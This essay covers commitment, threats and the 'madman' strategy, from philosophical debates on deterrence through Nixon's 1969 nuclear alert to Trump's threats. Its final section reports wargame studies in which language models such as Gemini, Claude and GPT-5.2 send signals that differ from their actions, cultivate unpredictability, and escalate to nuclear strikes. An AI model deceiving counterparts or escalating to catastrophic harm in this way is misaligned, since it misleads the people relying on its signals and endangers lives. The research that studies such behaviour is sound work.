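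Parfit has the stronger argument, at least about threats. A useful disposition can lead to a foolish act, just as a useful belief can be false. The two philosophers still agree on much of the practical advice. Both would have the man take the drug and the farmer become trustworthy if he could, but they disagree about how to judge what each man does afterwards.

The dispute bears on whether a threat will last. If the man on the island can still reason, he will try to get rid of his disposition when the threat of the bomb returns. An opponent who knows this has less reason to fear his stubbornness. Becoming irrational therefore works as a commitment only if the person cannot easily become rational again when the commitment is tested.

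### Why threats are harder to defend than promises

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier also withdraws his earlier defence of deterrence. A commitment passes his new test if carrying it out leaves a person better off than if he had never made it. The farmer who commits to returning his neighbour's help passes, because he ends up with 8 rather than 5.

Most threats fail this test. Suppose two neighbours maintain a shared lane, and one threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops helping. He would rather maintain it alone than have no usable lane. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had made no threat. A rational person can foresee this, so on Gauthier's account he cannot sincerely make the threat.

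A policy of making threats can sometimes pass this test. In the coercion example used earlier, a successful threat left the threatener 15 better off than letting defiance go unpunished, while punishing defiance left him 45 worse off. If he always punishes defiance, and four threats succeed for every one that fails, he gains 60 and loses 45, so the policy leaves him better off even though it includes punishing at a loss. Gauthier's own example is a firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices.

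This defence does not extend to threats of total disaster. Suppose a threatener gains 15 if a threat succeeds, but the threat has a 1% chance of failing and he would lose 1,000 by carrying it out. He gains about 5 on average by making the threat, but if it fails, he would need at least 67 earlier successes to make up the loss. Gauthier calls such threats "apocalyptic" and argues that a rational agent cannot sincerely make them, however good the odds. So although Gauthier is the leading defender of rational commitment, his view limits nuclear deterrence. A government that wants others to believe such a threat would have to bluff, hand the decision to someone or something else, or stop being rational in Gauthier's sense.

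### Whether a good person should make himself worse

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks what happens when the threatener is morally good as well as rational. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and do no good that could justify it. Kavka calls this a "special deterrent situation", and it has four conditions:

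- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
- That intention would very probably prevent the attack.
- The threatened harm is roughly as great as the harm of the attack, or smaller.
- If the attack happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka argues that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate even when retaliating would be wrong, although most people assume that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. An intention usually matters because it leads to the act, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. If it works, the occasion for retaliation never arises. The defender may have no wish to retaliate and may want the intention only because it prevents the attack.

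A rational and good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate, because he knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Resolving to retaliate anyway does not change those reasons. Kavka calls such a man "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". Someone who cared only about revenge would not have this difficulty.

One way out is for the defender to become a different sort of person. Strategists had considered handing retaliation to a vengeful subordinate or an automatic machine, and Kavka adds that the defender could entrust it to his own future self. He might enter a programme of re-education, hoping to learn to value retribution more than innocent lives. Kavka compares him to a lazy student who enrols at a good college to pick up his classmates' habits. The defender could try to become irrational instead, but Kavka thinks he is less likely to succeed at that than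 at changing his moral beliefs.

Kavka answers the objection that bluffing would be easier by pointing out that the defender can do both, and keep bluffing if he fails to corrupt himself. When the possible disaster is large enough, even a small improvement in the chance of preventing it could justify the attempt. If a government already intends to retaliate, the same reasoning implies that it might be wrong for that government to reform.

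Kavka assumes that when a great deal of suffering and injustice is at stake, a person should do whatever has the best expected result, provided that the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to corrupt one's own character can reject his conclusion. Kavka also expected few real cases to meet all four conditions, since bluffing usually has a fair chance of success. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, praises him for separating the paradoxical cases from ordinary deterrence. Lewis notes that forming the intention might be wrong for separate reasons, such as being too risky.

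Nuclear deterrence may be an exception to Kavka's point about bluffing. Many people take part in planning retaliation, so spies or leaks could reveal that a government is bluffing. Several strategists therefore claimed that deterrence works only if the government really intends to retaliate. If they were right, Kavka's problem is a practical one for nuclear states.

### Anger as a natural commitment

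Anger comes on quickly and without planning, whereas few people keep a drug ready to make themselves irrational during a robbery, and re-education takes time. An angry person may punish an offence even when doing so does them more harm than good. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed that emotions can guarantee threats and promises that self-interest alone would not support. The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

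Frank opened his book with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains that the Hatfields who killed several McCoys were acting against their own interests, and that Frank's theory depends on separating immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. Being the kind of person who takes revenge discourages others from attacking, even though an act of revenge may bring only trouble.

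The threatener in the coercion example prefers to punish if he is angry enough to value revenge at more than the extra 45 he loses by punishing. He may also be too angry to consider the loss at all. Either way, his anger is a response to provocation, so it resembles what McManus calls situational madness, and someone who leaves him alone is fairly safe.

People must be able to recognise anger before it can deter them. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) discuss the theory that smiles and scowls can be credible messages, and describe how psychologists have begun to test it. People can fake scowls, just as they can fake rants. If people who scowl but never take revenge did better than truly vengeful people, they would become more common until a scowl no longer predicted revenge.

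An example shows how good the mimics have to be. Suppose one person in ten is truly vengeful and looks furious 90% of the time when someone makes a demand on him. Everyone else tries to look furious but sometimes fails. The target's critical risk is 10%, and he gives in only to people who look furious. The threatener's payoffs are again 10 for success, −5 for backing down and −50 for punishing.

| How often a mimic looks furious | Vengeful person's average | Mimic's average | Chance that a furious-looking person is vengeful |
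|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 14% |
| 80% | 4 | 7 | 11% |

A vengeful person succeeds nine times out of ten and loses heavily the tenth time, for an average of 4. Mimics do worse than vengeful people if they can produce a furious expression less than 60% of the time, so the expression can remain useful even though many people fake it. If mimics succeed 80% of the time, they do better than vengeful people and will tend to replace them. Once fewer than about 9% of people are vengeful, the target should ignore furious expressions. Vengeful people then lose 50 in every encounter, while mimics lose only 5.

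Frank answered that emotions must be hard to fake, because otherwise people would have stopped relying on them. Collins, in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, doubts that faking them is very hard. He accepts evidence from Centorrino and colleagues that it is somewhat hard, but notes that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that mimics may be rare because they gain little, but then it is unclear why people trust emotional signals so much.

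But the signal does not have to be perfect. Friedman and Singh (2009) modelled large groups in which people differ in how vengeful they are and others can observe this only imperfectly. They argue that a taste for vengeance can survive under these conditions and can make a group much better off by discouraging people from exploiting each other. It is harder to show that human anger evolved for this reason, because anger could have spread for other reasons and still make threats believable today.

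### What angry negotiators gain

Making a threat may help produce the anger needed to carry it out. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that threats work by changing beliefs and emotions, and that they can have a large effect where standard game theory predicts none. In its experiment, threats deterred others and also made the people who issued them more willing to punish at their own expense. One plausible reason for this willingness is that a person who has made a threat expects the other side to comply, so defiance disappoints him more than if he had said nothing.

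Research on negotiation has mostly studied displays of anger. Jang and Bottom, in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, note that programmed angry messages increased concessions in a series of experiments. In one of the best known, *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead had participants negotiate by computer with an opponent whose emotional messages were scripted. Participants conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. A second experiment suggested that they used the opponent's emotion to infer his limit and adjusted their demands to match.

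This explanation holds even if everyone thinks the angry negotiator is rational. A seller who hears that the buyer is furious may conclude that the buyer cannot pay much more. In Ellsberg's terms, the seller has changed his estimate of the buyer's payoffs but may still trust the buyer to act on them.

In *Get Mad and Get More Than Even* (2006), Sinaceur and Tiedens found that people conceded more to an angry negotiator, whom they saw as tougher, but only when they had poor alternatives to a deal. A seller with another buyer waiting can walk away from an angry one.

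*The Advantages of Being Unpredictable* (2013), by Sinaceur and colleagues, comes closer to testing a madman strategy. In three experiments, negotiators either expressed one emotion consistently or switched between two, such as anger and happiness. One experiment used face-to-face pairs, another a simulated opponent, and the third a written scenario. People conceded more to negotiators whose emotions were inconsistent, apparently because they felt less control over the outcome. However, an inconsistent opponent may still be able to keep an agreement, and none of the opponents in the experiments seemed likely to do serious harm after getting what they wanted.

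Other experiments found that anger can backfire. Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef reported in *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (2013) that people made higher demands of negotiators who showed anger they didn't feel, because they trusted them less. When negotiators made themselves feel angry as well as look angry, the other side demanded less. This supports Frank's claim that people can often tell real anger from an imitation. Van Dijk and colleagues found in *A Social Functional Approach to Emotions in Bargaining* (2008) that people were more willing to deceive angry opponents. People also made angry opponents lower offers when a rejection would do little harm to the person making the offer.

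Real anger can also impair the angry person's judgement. *Anger and Strategic Behavior* reports two preregistered experiments with a "beauty contest", a game in which players choose numbers and try to come closest to a set fraction of the average choice. To do well, a player has to predict how far ahead the others will think. Participants whom the experimenters had angered chose numbers further from the equilibrium and earned significantly less. A statistical analysis suggested that more of them were choosing without any strategic reasoning. Sadness did not have the same effect. An angry bargainer may therefore get a larger concession and then misjudge when to accept it.

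These experiments isolate cause and effect well because researchers randomly decide who receives an angry message. A difference in concessions is therefore unlikely to arise because angry negotiators also tend to have stronger positions. But a scripted opponent has no anger to control and loses nothing if the talks collapse, so the experiments can test how people respond to anger but not whether becoming angry benefits a negotiator.

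The small sums at stake also make it hard to apply the results to a robbery or a nuclear crisis. Participants lose little money by giving way and face little danger by resisting. When the stakes are higher, fear might make people concede faster, or they might look much harder for signs of bluffing. They might also decide that a person who seems out of control is too dangerous to leave able to make another threat. Participants have little reason to consider this in a laboratory negotiation that ends after one deal.

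## The madman strategy in international politics

A laboratory negotiation ends once a deal is reached, but a government that gives in to a frightening opponent usually has to negotiate with him again. Machiavelli nevertheless wrote in 1517 that pretending to be mad can be very wise. In March 1959, about two weeks after his lecture on blackmail, Ellsberg gave one called "The Political Uses of Madness", and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn suggested in 1962 that it might help to "look a little crazy". Richard Nixon, the president most closely associated with the strategy, seems to have learned it from other politicians.

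### Where Nixon got the idea

Burr and Kimball (2015) trace Nixon's thinking to the Eisenhower administration's belief, when he was vice-president, that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. In May 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told India's prime minister that the United States would probably fight harder if the armistice talks failed, and assumed that the Indians would tell China. Twelve years later Eisenhower told President Johnson that he had threatened China with nuclear weapons through India, and that the threat had been decisive. A State Department official searched the files and found no record of anything so specific. Burr and Kimball think that Mao Zedong had more important reasons to stop fighting, so the threats Nixon took as a model may not have ended the war.

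Nixon also admired the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In 1985 he was still calling Khrushchev a master of nuclear threats "because he scared the hell out of people" (Krepon, 2015, *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory*). Khrushchev did scare people, but he never got Western troops out of Berlin.

The name comes from H. R. Haldeman, later Nixon's chief of staff. He recalled that during the 1968 campaign Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. Aides would let slip that Nixon was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Haldeman published this account ten years later and may not have remembered the exact words, but a record from the time supports it. In August 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a Pentagon official that the president's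 strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'".

### From feints to an alert

When Nixon took office in January 1969, he wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from South Vietnam as the Americans withdrew theirs. He and Kissinger hoped the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to agree. Nixon told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that Moscow supplied 85% of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there. In March, Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum that proposed making Moscow fear that the Americans were running out of patience and might "get out of control".

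The first proposals were for feints. Military planners suggested an actual or pretended "technical escalation", in which experts on chemical, biological and radiological weapons would visit the Far East. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, passed this on but commented that he was more impressed by the disadvantages than by the chance of progress, and Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous. In the spring the navy practised laying mines in the Philippines so that North Vietnam would expect a blockade of Haiphong, its main port, but North Vietnam made no concessions.

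In July Nixon asked a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, to warn the North Vietnamese government that without a settlement by 1 November he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". Kissinger's staff meanwhile turned Duck Hook, a plan to mine Haiphong, into a plan for a short, violent campaign of mining and bombing. One paper from September included nuclear strikes on three passes between North Vietnam and Laos and on two railway lines to China. According to Krepon, however, Burr and Kimball found no evidence that Nixon and Kissinger seriously intended to use nuclear weapons.

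In late September Nixon telephoned Kissinger, by arrangement, while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The message for Dobrynin was that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

Nixon was already having doubts about the campaign. Opponents of the war had planned huge demonstrations for mid-October and mid-November, on either side of his deadline, and he worried about "horrible results" if he escalated between them. On 8 October Laird sent him a critique of the military's own version of the plan, warning that it might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and kill many civilians, and that the military had not shown it would be decisive. Nixon gave up the attack. Like the bluffer in the earlier example, he now had an ultimatum about to expire and no wish to carry out the threat. He ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert instead.

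### What Nixon ordered and what Moscow noticed

On 9 October General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, learned that the White House wanted to show the Soviet Union that American forces were getting ready "for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". The alert, which the Pentagon called a readiness test, ran from 13 to 30 October without a change in DEFCON, the armed forces' formal alert level. The documents in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) show that the White House wanted Soviet intelligence to detect the measures without becoming alarmed.

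Commanders cancelled training flights, imposed radio silence, put more bombers on ground alert and sent as many missile submarines to sea as they could. American warships manoeuvred in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. A destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship, the *Svirsk*, while a small drone helicopter filmed the crew as they noticed it.

In the last days of the alert, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew an operation called Giant Lance. The order that Burr and Kimball published assigned the aircraft to an orbit over eastern Alaska. Suri gives a more dramatic account in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, describing eighteen of them racing towards the Soviet Union's eastern border.

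American intelligence agencies watched for a response and found little. Wheeler reported on 22 October that the Soviet navy had noticed the ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the CIA recorded that some Soviet ships had reversed course in the Red Sea. But on 27 October the CIA saw no sign of "acute concern", and nothing about the alert in Soviet news or diplomacy. When Burr and Kimball published their book in 2015, most of the intelligence on Soviet reactions was still secret, and they had found no mention of the alert in Soviet officials' memoirs. Krepon nevertheless concludes from the book that Moscow noticed and responded in a low-key way. There is clearer evidence of a reaction from the Soviet navy than from the Soviet leadership, and naval officers had no reason to connect the extra American ships with the peace talks in Paris.

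On 17 October Kissinger told Haldeman that he had "all sorts of signal-type activity" going on around the world, and he thought Dobrynin's request to see Nixon might mean a breakthrough. But at the meeting Dobrynin, who had been ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis, thought Nixon was bluffing. Burr and Kimball conclude that the alert had no effect on Soviet policy or on North Vietnam's position in the talks. The deadline passed without the threatened attack, and the Americans went on fighting until January 1973.

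### Vietnam or China

Whether the alert failed depends partly on what it was for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not find a definitive explanation. They suggested that Nixon may have wanted Moscow to believe he was ready to use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, or that he may have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, whose border dispute with the Soviet Union had turned violent that year.

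There is evidence for the second possibility. American intelligence had reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Kissinger does not mention the alert in his memoirs, but he writes that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China. If the alert was meant to deter a Soviet attack on China, North Vietnam's lack of concessions does not show that it failed, and the attack never came. But Soviet leaders could have had many other reasons for not starting a nuclear war with their neighbour, so it is hard to establish that the alert deterred them.

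The evidence from 1969 supports the Vietnam explanation more strongly than the China one. The orders mention 1 November, the date in the ultimatum. Haldeman's diary records that Kissinger was trying to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese, and the White House filed its reports on Soviet reactions with its Vietnam papers. More than 35 years later, Kissinger told Suri that "something had to be done" to back up earlier American threats and push the Soviets for help in Vietnam, although he denied that there had ever been a madman theory. Nixon may have had both purposes, but the China explanation relies much more on later recollections and on what would have made sense at the time.

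The dispute also helps to explain the result. Wheeler, who ran the alert, told Laird a week after it ended that he could not measure its success because he did not know its objectives. Soviet analysts, who knew less than he did, would have had to infer from unexplained aircraft and ship movements that Nixon was angry about Vietnam and wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam for concessions. Even if they had worked this out, Moscow might not have been able to get those concessions, because North Vietnam had its own reasons for fighting. Schelling had pointed out that a threat is useless against someone who cannot comply.

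The signal was also weak for the same reason as the ranting discussed earlier, because a sane president can cancel training flights and send submarines to sea too. Nixon had ordered that the measures not be threatening, which ruled out anything that only a reckless president would do. Krepon thinks Nixon had little choice, because he could not frighten the Kremlin enough without also frightening the American public and the allies.

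Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged that Nixon's nuclear alert produced "the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. They found that officials resisted some of the president's orders, ignored or only partly obeyed others, and carried out others more vigorously when that suited their own organisations. They therefore described the forces' actions as only "loosely coupled" to what Nixon wanted.

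The Pentagon had also scheduled a worldwide exercise that month, called High Heels, in which commanders would practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. An intelligence official warned that Soviet listeners might intercept a message from the exercise while real American bombers were standing ready. Kissinger refused to postpone the alert, so Laird cut the exercise back to officials in the Washington area.

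In Schelling's rowing boat example, the passenger can feel the boat rock and knows what will make it stop. Nixon created some risk of an accident in 1969, but this put almost no pressure on the people he hoped to coerce, because they could hardly see the risk and did not know how to end it.

### Reputations for madness across many leaders

Nixon's case alone cannot show whether the strategy usually fails or whether he carried it out badly. *Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus 2019, in print 2021) was the first study to test the strategy statistically across many cases. McManus used news reports to code how strong a reputation for madness each leader had.

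She then looked at general deterrence, which is a leader's success in discouraging others from challenging him, and crisis bargaining, which happens once a dispute has begun. A reputation for madness harmed general deterrence. It was sometimes harmful in crisis bargaining too, but could help under certain conditions. McManus concludes that the harm probably comes from a commitment problem, in which opponents do not trust a leader who seems mad to leave them alone if they give way.

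News reports are a reasonable but imperfect measure of a leader's public reputation. A foreign ministry may know a leader better than journalists do. Journalists may also call a leader crazy because he has just picked a fight, in which case the conflict produced the reputation. Governments sometimes call an enemy mad to justify attacking him, and newspapers repeat the claim.

A third factor might also cause both the reputation and the conflict. Suppose that a reputation for madness has no effect at all, but that isolated leaders are more likely than others both to acquire one and to face challenges:

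| | Leaders | Seen as mad | Chance of a challenge in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolated** | 100 | 40 | 30% |
| **Well connected** | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Of the 50 leaders whom people see as mad, 13 (26%) can expect a challenge, compared with 27 (18%) of the other 150. Seeming mad makes no difference in this example, but someone who compared only these two percentages would conclude that it is dangerous. A researcher can adjust for isolation if she can measure it, but there may be other such factors that nobody has measured.

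Crises create a different problem, because governments choose whether to enter them. Suppose a leader has 100 rivals, half of them timid and half determined. If he seems ordinary, all 100 challenge him, the timid ones back down when he threatens them, and he wins half of his crises. If he seems mad, only the 50 determined rivals challenge him, and he wins none of his crises, even though his reputation has prevented 50 challenges. A study of crises alone could therefore easily underestimate the strategy. But if fear were keeping many rivals away, leaders with a reputation for madness should do well at general deterrence, and McManus found the opposite.

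### Why giving in may not bring safety

The commitment problem that McManus identifies is the problem of assurance, and it is easy to put into numbers. Suppose again that conceding costs the target 10 and that punishment leaves it at −100, whether or not it has conceded. Let p be the chance that the leader punishes defiance and r the chance that he punishes the target even if it complies. Then

- defying him costs the target 100p on average;
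- complying costs it 10(1 − r) + 100r, or 10 + 90r.

Complying is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.1 + 0.9r. If r is zero, the threshold is Ellsberg's critical risk of 10%. Each percentage point the leader adds to r raises the threshold by 0.9 points.

| Chance of punishment after defiance (p) | Chance of punishment after compliance (r) | Average loss from defying | Average loss from complying | What the target does |
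|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30 | 10 | Yields |
| 30% | 20% | 30 | 28 | Yields |
| 30% | 30% | 30 | 37 | Resists |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 55 | Resists |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 91 | Resists |

A leader gets his way if he is 30% likely to punish defiance (p) and certain to spare those who comply (r = 0), but not if he is 50% likely to attack in either case, even though he is then more frightening. If p and r are equal, the target should resist at any level of danger short of certainty, since conceding means giving something up without becoming any safer. A leader who wants to benefit from seeming mad therefore has to raise p much more than r, which is why McManus expects madness about a single issue to work better than madness about everything.

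The same calculation can explain the finding on general deterrence. For a rival considering a challenge to a leader, complying means leaving him alone. If the leader seems likely to lash out anyway, compliance is less attractive, and the rival may prefer to weaken the leader first.

By this measure, the idea Nixon described to Haldeman was fairly well designed. People might expect a man enraged by the Vietnam War to calm down when it ended, so r would be low. In the *New York Times* in 2017, Jonathan Stevenson contrasted this with Donald Trump's threats against North Korea. He argued that Nixon suggested he had been pushed too far and would return to his senses, whereas Trump threatened people so routinely that nobody could expect him to stop. Nixon's difficulty in 1969 was with p, because Dobrynin did not believe him.

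### Experiments on perceived madness

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning people to read about a mad leader or an ordinary one. Schwartz (2023) did this in five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius*. He suspected that earlier researchers had underestimated what a leader gains abroad by seeming mad and had paid too little attention to what he loses at home.

As suspected, the experiments found that perceived madness gave a leader a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly damaged his standing with his own public. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier work found, although he thinks the damage at home may cancel the benefit.

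A domestic penalty can easily outweigh a small advantage from seeming mad. In the coercion example, a threatener's payoff is 15 higher if the target yields than if the target defies him and he does not carry out the threat. If seeming mad makes the target 10 percentage points more likely to yield, it gains him 1.5 on average, so any domestic penalty above 1.5 leaves him worse off.

Political damage at home can also affect whether a leader's threat works. It might make the threat more convincing, because fewer sane leaders will copy a display that hurts them at home, or less convincing, if the other side expects the public to stop the leader from carrying it out. The second effect seems to have been stronger in 1969. Nixon's fear of protests led him to abandon the attack and to hide the alert from the Americans whose alarm might have made it look serious.

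These results conflict less with McManus's than they might seem to, because a survey respondent reacts once to a short description of a leader, while a real government watches him for years, has advisers who suspect he is pretending, and can arm itself or look for allies. The experiments are better evidence that perceived madness can change how people respond to a threat, but McManus's data better show what such a reputation does for a leader over time.

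### The case against the strategy

The political scientists Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge made the fullest argument against the strategy in "The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability" (2020). They argue that madman tactics have typically failed, both before Trump's presidency and during his first term, for three reasons. Targets often miss the message the leader thinks he is sending. When they do receive it, they may not believe it. Even if they believe it, they may refuse to give in because they doubt he can be trusted afterwards.

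The 1969 alert is a good example of the first two failures. The third, the assurance problem, makes the strategy hard to repair. A leader can overcome disbelief by behaving more wildly and more often, but this also gives the target more reason to think he will be dangerous whatever it does.

One reply is that Schwartz's experiments suggest perceived madness has some coercive value when people do receive the message and believe it. Another is that the record of failure has no baseline for comparison. Leaders resort to extreme threats when ordinary ones have already failed, as Nixon did, so a low success rate might reflect the difficulty of the cases. North Vietnam had been fighting for years and had withstood heavy bombing, and a president known for calm probably would not have made it concede either.

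Historians may also overlook successes, because a government that quietly drops a plan for fear of an unstable neighbour may leave no crisis to study. But McManus's result on general deterrence suggests that such hidden successes are not common enough to outweigh the additional challenges. The strategy remains defensible only for a leader whose apparent madness is confined to one issue, whose opponent understands what he wants, and whose public will tolerate the performance.

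### Trump's threats and what they obtained

Trump has tried the strategy more openly than Nixon did. In 2017, according to Axios, he told his trade negotiators to warn South Korea that "this crazy guy will pull out of the deal" unless it made concessions at once. During the 2024 campaign he presented his unpredictability as a way to deter China from attacking or blockading Taiwan. McManus has argued that this openness defeats the purpose, because a leader who announces that he is using the madman theory reveals that he is sane.

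Some of Trump's targets did concede. In 2018 Turkey released Andrew Brunson, an American pastor, after Trump had threatened its economy. A prisoner's release suits this kind of threat because the target can comply fully in one act, which leaves the threatener little more to demand on that subject. South Korea also accepted a revised trade agreement in 2018, but a trade agreement protects a country only as long as the other side respects it. In July 2025 Trump threatened South Korea with a 25% tariff anyway. South Korea settled for 15% and promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, but in January 2026 Trump threatened to restore the 25% rate because its parliament had been slow to approve the deal. A government treated this way may keep making concessions, but it has learned not to expect them to end the demands.

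America's trading partners responded differently to the tariffs that Trump announced in April 2025. The European Union and Japan accepted higher American tariffs than before in return for relief from worse ones. China retaliated and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers needed, and in May the two governments agreed to reduce most of the new tariffs. Trump had already suspended many of the others for 90 days, after a sharp fall in the bond market. Observers could reasonably infer that he did weigh consequences, at least when investors reacted badly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. The administration turned to other laws, but its trading partners now had reason to question whether it could carry out the threats they had made concessions to avoid.

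The NATO allies may have made the largest concession. For years Trump had cast doubt on whether he would defend members that spent too little on their armed forces, and in June 2025 the alliance set a target of 5% of national income for defence and related spending by 2035. His threats probably contributed, as did Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which gave European governments a strong reason to rearm whoever was president. The allies would also have had reason to rearm if they had simply concluded that Trump did not value the alliance, so their decision can be explained without assuming they thought him irrational. Whether the concession lasts depends on the budgets that later governments pass.

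With Iran, Trump's unpredictability worked best as a means of surprise. In June 2025 he said that he would decide within two weeks whether to join Israel's attack on Iran, and American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites a few days later. This resembles Schelling's example of a government that randomises its air sorties, and it gave Iran less time to prepare. Trump's unpredictability achieved less as coercion. Iran agreed to a ceasefire but did not give up its claim to enrich uranium, the concession Trump had demanded, and the United States and Israel attacked it again at the end of February 2026.

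Iranian leaders could draw two opposite lessons from the first attack. Trump had given them 60 days to reach an agreement, and the bombing began after the deadline passed, so they might conclude that he punishes defiance. But Israel attacked two days before another round of talks with the Americans was due, which suggests that negotiating with him offers little protection. The first lesson raises p and the second raises r. By the formula above, a threat loses force if r rises too far.

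## How language models behave in crises and negotiations

Researchers can run a simulated crisis many times with different players, which they can't do with a historical event such as the nuclear alert of 1969. In recent years, several researchers have cast large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as national leaders in simulated crises. They can also have a model write out its reasons before it acts, although those reasons may not be what produced the choice.

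*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early wargame study, found that all five models it tested escalated in patterns that were hard to predict. This unpredictability may be noise, whereas a madman strategy requires a player to be unpredictable on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether models do this.

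### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of Alpha and Beta, two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn a model assessed its opponent and itself, predicted the opponent's next move, and then produced a signal and an action. The signal announced what the model intended to do, but its action could differ. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only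 descriptions of the options. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

Nine games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. The wins below are from games between different models.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions that matched the signal | Opponents' ratings of its signals as highly credible |
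|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 51% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 52% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 21% |

Gemini came closest to a deliberate madman strategy. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne found that it treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and 0% for GPT-5.2. Its actions went well beyond its signals 24% of the time and fell well short 26% of the time, so an opponent who distrusted a signal still could not tell whether Gemini would do more or less than it had signaled. Gemini was also the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike.

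Gemini won four of its 12 games against rivals, the worst record of the three models. It split its games with GPT-5.2 and lost five of six to Claude. A model exactly as good as its opponents would win four or fewer of 12 games about 19% of the time, so this record is only weak evidence that unpredictability hurt Gemini. It also gives no sign that unpredictability helped.

Claude was more selective about when it was unpredictable. When its action scored below 200, a range that includes no nuclear explosions, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 it went further than its signal 70% of the time, and above 500 it did so 60% of the time. Opponents could see a record of the last five turns, and the worst breaches stayed visible longer, yet they did not learn to expect more than Claude announced. Claude won eight of its 12 games.

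GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in games without a deadline, where it announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents believed it would not respond in kind, so they escalated. It lost all four of those games despite having the stronger nuclear force. It resembled Schelling's reasonable bargainer, whose opponents know where he will retreat, although it seems to have held back to avoid escalation, even if that meant losing.

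Deadlines made GPT-5.2 less restrained. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to outright victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of 18 turns before choosing a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes against Gemini, which had expected only conventional war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it planned to.

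The change is unlikely to be luck. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in its eight deadline games. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the rest of the story. In one deadline scenario, he told the model that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told it that its regime faced destruction and that it had to consider every option.

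### How much the leader's profile explains

Payne gave each side a profile of its leader, and Beta's leader was already a madman of sorts. The profile described him as "known for unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing" and "prone to dramatic gestures but ultimately calculating", with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado". Alpha's briefing warned that Beta's leader was erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk.

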